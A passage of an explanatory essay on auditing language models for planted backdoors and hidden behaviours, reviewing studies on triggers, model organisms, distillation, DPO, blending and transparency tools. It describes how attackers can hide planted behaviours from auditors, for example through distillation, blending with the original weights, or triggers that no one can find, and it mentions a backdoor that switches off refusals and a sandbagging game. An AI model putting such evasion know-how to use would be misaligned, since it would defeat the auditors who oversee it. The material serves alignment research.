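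An auditor could also misread the list. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and the method correctly ranked words about refusal highly. But in one version of this test, the method ranked them just as highly for a control model trained on the same prompts to refuse every time. An auditor could infer from these words that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

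Attackers can also hide changes from weight comparisons, but they need different techniques from the ones that work against activation and output comparisons. No method in the study resisted both.

Under Hubinger's rules, the auditor would have no reference model whose weights could be subtracted from those of the audited model. Researchers can translate a single model's weights into words, but the planted behaviour would then be hidden among everything else the model has learned. The auditor that Liu and Yang tested recovered relationships from weights alone, in networks with up to 3,457 weights. The language model that Petrowitsch and colleagues used has 4 billion weights, about a million times as many.

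A judge who forbids running the target must also define what counts as running it. Anyone with the weights can carry out the model's calculations, and most ways of reading weights involve a few of those calculations. For example, translating weights into words often uses the model's final step.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also describe a way to search for the trigger by running the target. It puts each token in the vocabulary into a short message, runs the target on the message, and looks for tokens whose activations match what the changed weights respond to. One variant replaces these activations with the vector that the model assigns to each token before the first layer, so the target never processes a message. A judge could let the auditor calculate with single tokens but not with sequences of them. This rule would allow the variant but still prevent the auditor from asking the target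 questions.

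## Whether the planted behaviours are realistic

Hubinger was wary of tight rules on auditors partly because he wanted evidence that transparency tools work, and partly because he expected the rules to affect what attackers plant. If the auditor can test the model on anything, the attacker has to find a behaviour that thorough testing misses. Hubinger predicted that such behaviours exist and thought they would be worth finding for their own sake.

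If a rule tightly limits the data an auditor may use, the attacker only has to plant a fault that the permitted data won't trigger. For example, if the auditor may use only Reddit posts, the attacker can plant a fault that appears when a prompt is laid out like an entry in a land register. Anyone who typed in one such entry would find the fault, so only the rule keeps it hidden. Auditors adapt to the rule too, and might generate an imitation encyclopedia because the judge has banned the real one. Nobody checking a model before release would need to do this.

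But attackers may not be able to hide behaviours from an auditor who can test freely, which is why Hubinger proposed the restrictions only as a fallback. For example, a model fine-tuned to have a political slant will probably show it in many ordinary conversations. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game suggests that attackers can sometimes hide behaviours even so, because its auditors did badly under rules that limited their time and not their inputs.

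Some triggers are also impossible to find by testing. Hubinger mentions an example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in which a model would misbehave only when it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but nobody can currently work them out, so no auditor could write the prompt. Hubinger concludes that a model's good behaviour in every situation people can check never guarantees that it is safe.

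A made-up password is nearly as hard to find and much easier to plant. It imitates sabotage reasonably well, but is less convincing as an imitation of a fault that arises by accident when a developer trains its own model.

A planted behaviour can be unrealistic because testing exposes it too easily or because of how the attacker installed it. The data rules affect only what testing can expose. The traces that Minder and colleagues found on unrelated text let an auditor bypass those rules, but the traces may be a side effect of narrow fine-tuning and absent from real faults.

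### One behaviour, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of installing a behaviour matters. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to show some behaviour so that researchers can study it, like the target model in an auditing game. The team made 61 model organisms from two small language models, Google's Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data. Each has one of three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes in discussions of food, or mentioning submarines in discussions of military subjects.

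Six of the seven training methods start with a finished model and train it further. The researchers used three kinds of data for this:

- conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour;
- made-up documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that imply it;
- pairs of answers in which the answer showing the behaviour counts as the better one, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

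They used each kind of data both alone and mixed equally with unrelated data. For the seventh method, they repeated OLMo's original DPO stage, which used about 378,000 pairs, but worked the behaviour into less than 2.5 per cent of the data. This "integrated" training approximates what would have happened if the developers' own data had favoured the behaviour.

A model that shows its behaviour more often is easier to catch, however it was trained. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until the different versions of each behaviour appeared about equally often. The OLMo models mentioned submarines in 75 to 81 per cent of answers to military prompts, compared with 21 per cent for the unaltered model. They gave false cake facts in 23 to 31 per cent of answers about cakes, and favoured Italian food in 9 to 15 per cent of answers about food. On unrelated prompts, the planted behaviours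 almost never appeared. *AuditBench* also has several versions of each behaviour but does not match their rates, so the models that are easier to catch may just show their behaviours more often.

In the main test, activation oracles received the differences between the altered and original models' activations on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. A language model that didn't know the behaviour then tried to identify it from the oracles' descriptions, and was right 41.1 per cent of the time on average.

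The researchers then made 96 more models by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Each student started as a clean copy of the other base model, so Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers and vice versa. The students showed the behaviours about as often as their teachers, but accuracy on the students averaged 16.3 per cent. It fell for every behaviour and both base models, by 5 to 55 percentage points.

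Accuracy also varied with how the teacher had been trained. It was 28.9 per cent for students of teachers trained on conversations, 21.7 per cent for those of teachers trained on documents, and 5.6 per cent for those of teachers trained by DPO. Accuracy was also low for the integrated models, at 10.8 per cent. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data written to install a behaviour often has an unnatural style, which may make the resulting model easier to read. A student, by contrast, learns only from its teacher's answers, which are mostly in the teacher's usual style.

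The logit lens also gave very different results for models that behaved alike. The researchers used it to turn the activation differences into words, then added up the probabilities of words related to the behaviour. At the most revealing layer, the total was 69 per cent for the OLMo submarine model trained only on conversations and 3 per cent for the integrated model, although the integrated model mentioned submarines slightly more often.

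No training method was always the easiest to read, and the ranking changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Integrated training gave the most consistent results, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for activation oracles and steering. Shuffling the training data made little difference, which suggests that chance doesn't explain the gaps between methods. But the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour, which the tools rarely detected, so the scores had little room to vary.

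Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect either. Across eight comparisons of OLMo models, it made the activation oracles much less accurate in two, much more accurate in two, and about as accurate in four. Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in far less ordinary text was enough to weaken the traces. The new result has a flaw, since about 36 per cent of one dataset that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in were duplicates, which they noticed only after the experiments. Even so, an attacker can't rely on mixing to hide a behaviour.

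The tools generally did better when the original model was available for comparison. Without it, the logit lens total for the submarine model trained on conversations fell from 69 per cent to about 0.001 per cent at the same layer. Hubinger's rules would withhold the original, so most of the higher scores in this study come from audits that would break those rules. The researchers add that many real models have no obvious reference model either.

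The models have only about a billion parameters, and their behaviours are much simpler than deception or sandbagging. Integrated training also changes only one late stage of a developer's process. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that a model acquires earlier in training to be even harder to detect, but they haven't tested this.

### Models that stay close to the original

Wang and colleagues report an apparently opposite result in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They argue that researchers have concentrated on installing the behaviour and neglected the damage this does to the rest of the model. They compare each altered model with its original on general knowledge, chat quality, the style of its written reasoning, and how clearly its activations reveal the training. One of the OLMo cake models scored 3.9 for chat quality, compared with 5.3 for the original model and 5.6 for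 the integrated version. A tool that works on the damaged model may not work on a model that somebody would release.

They applied these checks to 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. The logit lens produced more words related to the planted behaviour for models that had kept more of their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The rank correlation was 0.76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.39 to 0.92), where 1 would mean identical orderings. So the models most like the original were the easiest to read. Distillation and integrated training, which are supposed to be more realistic, usually made models harder to read.

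Both findings can be true because they concern different ways of using the tools. The correlation of 0.76 is for the logit lens applied to the altered model alone. When the lens was applied to differences from the original model, the correlation was only 0.16, and the activation oracles showed no significant correlation in either setting. The main results in *The Model Organism Lottery* come from comparisons with the original. A training method that changes the model very little leaves less for a comparison to detect. It may also leave the model's own representations more orderly, which would help a tool that translates them directly into words.

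The two studies also cover different models. The 19 models include only three with integrated training and no distilled ones. Most of the correlation reflects the difference between DPO and ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Among models with the same behaviour, the DPO versions usually scored higher on both MMLU and the logit lens. A model can stay close to its original in this sense without acquiring its behaviour in a realistic way.

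It remains disputed whether the logit lens was detecting the planted behaviours at all. To estimate how high a score could arise by chance, Szablewski and colleagues scored models for behaviours they didn't have, for example by looking for submarine words in a cake model. Without a reference model, no logit lens score at the middle layer exceeded this chance level, and scores at later layers were mostly lower still.

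The submarine words that Wang and colleagues list as examples, such as "ships", "Mines" and "defenders", come from the same middle layer. Their total probability was below 0.1 per cent even for the highest-scoring model. The unaltered model might produce these words too, in which case the correlation would show only that gently trained models keep more of its vocabulary at that layer. Running the lens on the unaltered model would help to settle this.

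The papers also disagree about how often the cake models misbehave. Wang and colleagues report a rate of 71 per cent for two of the models, compared with 23 to 31 per cent in the original study, so the two teams may have measured the behaviour differently.

Wang and colleagues found a misleading correlation of this kind in their own data. Among 80 of the original *Pando* models, auditors worked out the hidden rule more often when the model had kept more of its general abilities. But this was equally true of an auditor that saw only ten inputs and the model's yes-or-no answers, which followed the rule regardless of those abilities.

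The correlation arose because some of the planted rules were simpler than they looked. A three-level decision tree may give the same answer on both sides of a branch, so in practice it depends on a single field. Simple rules are easier to work out, and installing them seems to do less damage to the model. The correlation disappeared once the researchers allowed for how simple the rules were. Their earlier comparison avoids this problem because it used the same rules before and after retraining.

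They also trained medical models with a bias about the patient's sex, age or race, and audited 163 of them. Closeness to the original model had no consistent effect. They examined the models with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that allows for differences in how layers represent information. Among the models biased about sex, those with better chat quality tended to show fewer words about the bias in the lens's output, but among the models biased about race, those with better medical accuracy tended to show more. All three white-box tools helped the auditor with the race models, but steering made the auditor slightly worse with the age models. Realistic models are therefore not consistently harder or easier to audit.

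To make model organisms more realistic, Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO and then blending the result with the original model:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights.

At q = 1 the model keeps everything it learned, and at q = 0 it is the original model. In one model biased about age, the bias appeared on roughly three quarters of the relevant questions at q = 0.8, about as often as at q = 1. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to count as installed. As q fell, the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved back towards the original's.

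The attacker in Hubinger's game may modify the model in any way, and so could use either blending or distillation. Both take far fewer resources than repeating a developer's training. An attacker who wants to evade transparency tools could also use them to make a less artificial model, even if the judge restricts the auditor's inputs.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem of installation by studying behaviours that nobody planted. Their method, called CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to existing prompts, mostly from real users' conversations with chatbots. For their evaluation, it works as follows:

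1. The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times.
2. A second language model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them.
3. The second model edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 different ways and runs the target 30 times on each version, to see which changes affect the behaviour.
4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the proposed explanation.

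For Google's Gemma-3-27B, this produced 1,408 investigations. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. After removing vague, unreliable and confounded claims, they had 1,294 left. They then tested whether a transparency tool helped an auditor judge which claims were true.

The auditor had read-only access, because editing the prompt or the activations would have revealed the answer. Olah banned error cases for a similar reason. But the read-only rule was narrower than a ban on testing, because the auditor still saw the behaviour and only could not experiment with its cause.

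The three tools still gave no uplift when the researchers varied how often the auditor could use each tool and how much text it covered. Compared with an auditor that had only the conversation, the AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out.

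Similar tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning often makes a model represent something unrelated to the prompt. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for example, the auditor can look for concepts that are active even though the conversation never mentions them. The cause of a natural behaviour, however, is usually in the prompt. When Gemma misstated the range of a function because its parameters were called max and min, the auditor could see both the names and the mistake. The auditor still needed to know whether the names had caused the mistake, and the tools hardly ever showed that.

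This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of test differ in the auditor's task as well as in the origin of the behaviour. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find an unknown behaviour, while in the CHIVE test the auditor already knows the behaviour and has to judge one possible cause. A tool could be good at suggesting what to look for but no help in choosing between causes.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that suggesting a cause is often the easy part. They took four published cases in which researchers had used a tool to discover the cause of some behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. But someone had to notice the behaviour before describing it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still be useful for suggesting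 what a fine-tuned model is hiding.

They also acknowledge that the task has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the model can test the edit. An entire investigation costs about two dollars. They use the task as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer. If a tool can't explain behaviours with clear causes, that is a bad sign for harder cases, though those may differ in ways that matter.

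The read-only rule also means that nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, because some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit. All three tools read activations, so the result doesn't cover methods that examine weights or trace circuits. The same tools might also do better if they were used differently.

For auditing games, the most important limitation of CHIVE is its choice of behaviours. The researchers left out any behaviour that occurred in fewer than 30 per cent of answers, because rarer ones are harder to measure reliably, and they preferred behaviours with a clear cause. The behaviours are natural, but ordinary testing had already revealed them, so CHIVE can't show whether tools would help with the hidden failures that Hubinger had in mind.

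### Inputs and installation

The Lottery models suggest that changing how a behaviour is trained into a model can make an audit much harder, even if the data rule stays the same. The activation oracles always read the same kind of unrelated prompts, and the researchers matched the rates of the behaviours, but average accuracy was 25 points lower on the distilled models.

Szablewski and colleagues also ran a smaller test that varied the inputs. They used sparse autoencoders to compare 12 altered Gemma models with the original, first on 50 general prompts and then on 20 prompts about the subject of the planted behaviour that didn't mention the behaviour itself. On the general prompts, only one model scored above chance on the main measure. On the subject prompts, all five submarine models scored above chance on both measures, while only one of the seven Italian food models scored above chance,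 on just one measure.

Better inputs made a nearly useless tool useful for the submarine models but hardly helped for the Italian food models. The estimates of chance are rough, because each rests on only seven control scores. The auditor would also need to have guessed the subject already, as with the hints that auditors in *AuditBench* could give their helper models.

The effect of the inputs probably depends on how the behaviour was installed, and vice versa. Suppose an auditor examines 100 models that an attacker has narrowly fine-tuned and 100 distilled models with the same behaviours. The figures below are invented.

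| Models | Found with any input | Found with Reddit posts only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrowly fine-tuned | 85 | 80 |
| Distilled | 60 | 20 |

Under the Reddit rule, the auditor succeeds five fewer times with the fine-tuned models, because their traces appear on almost any text. It succeeds 40 fewer times with the distilled models, where it more often has to trigger the behaviour to find it. Someone who tested the rule only on fine-tuned models would conclude that it made little difference.

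The real figures could be quite different, since nobody seems to have compared Hubinger's data rules across training methods. But the risk is a good reason to follow Szablewski and colleagues' advice to test tools on models made in several ways, including distillation, and to match how often the behaviour appears.

Such a comparison still wouldn't test Hubinger's prediction that free testing leads attackers to plant more realistic behaviours. In these studies, no attacker chose the training method in response to an auditor, and the behaviours were easy to trigger. The submarine models mentioned submarines in most of their answers about military history, so a few questions on the subject would reveal the behaviour. Researchers would need attackers who know the input rule and choose the trigger and training method in response to it. The researchers could still match how often the behaviours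 appear, even if a trigger is a password that no auditor would guess, because the judge knows the password and can measure how often it works.
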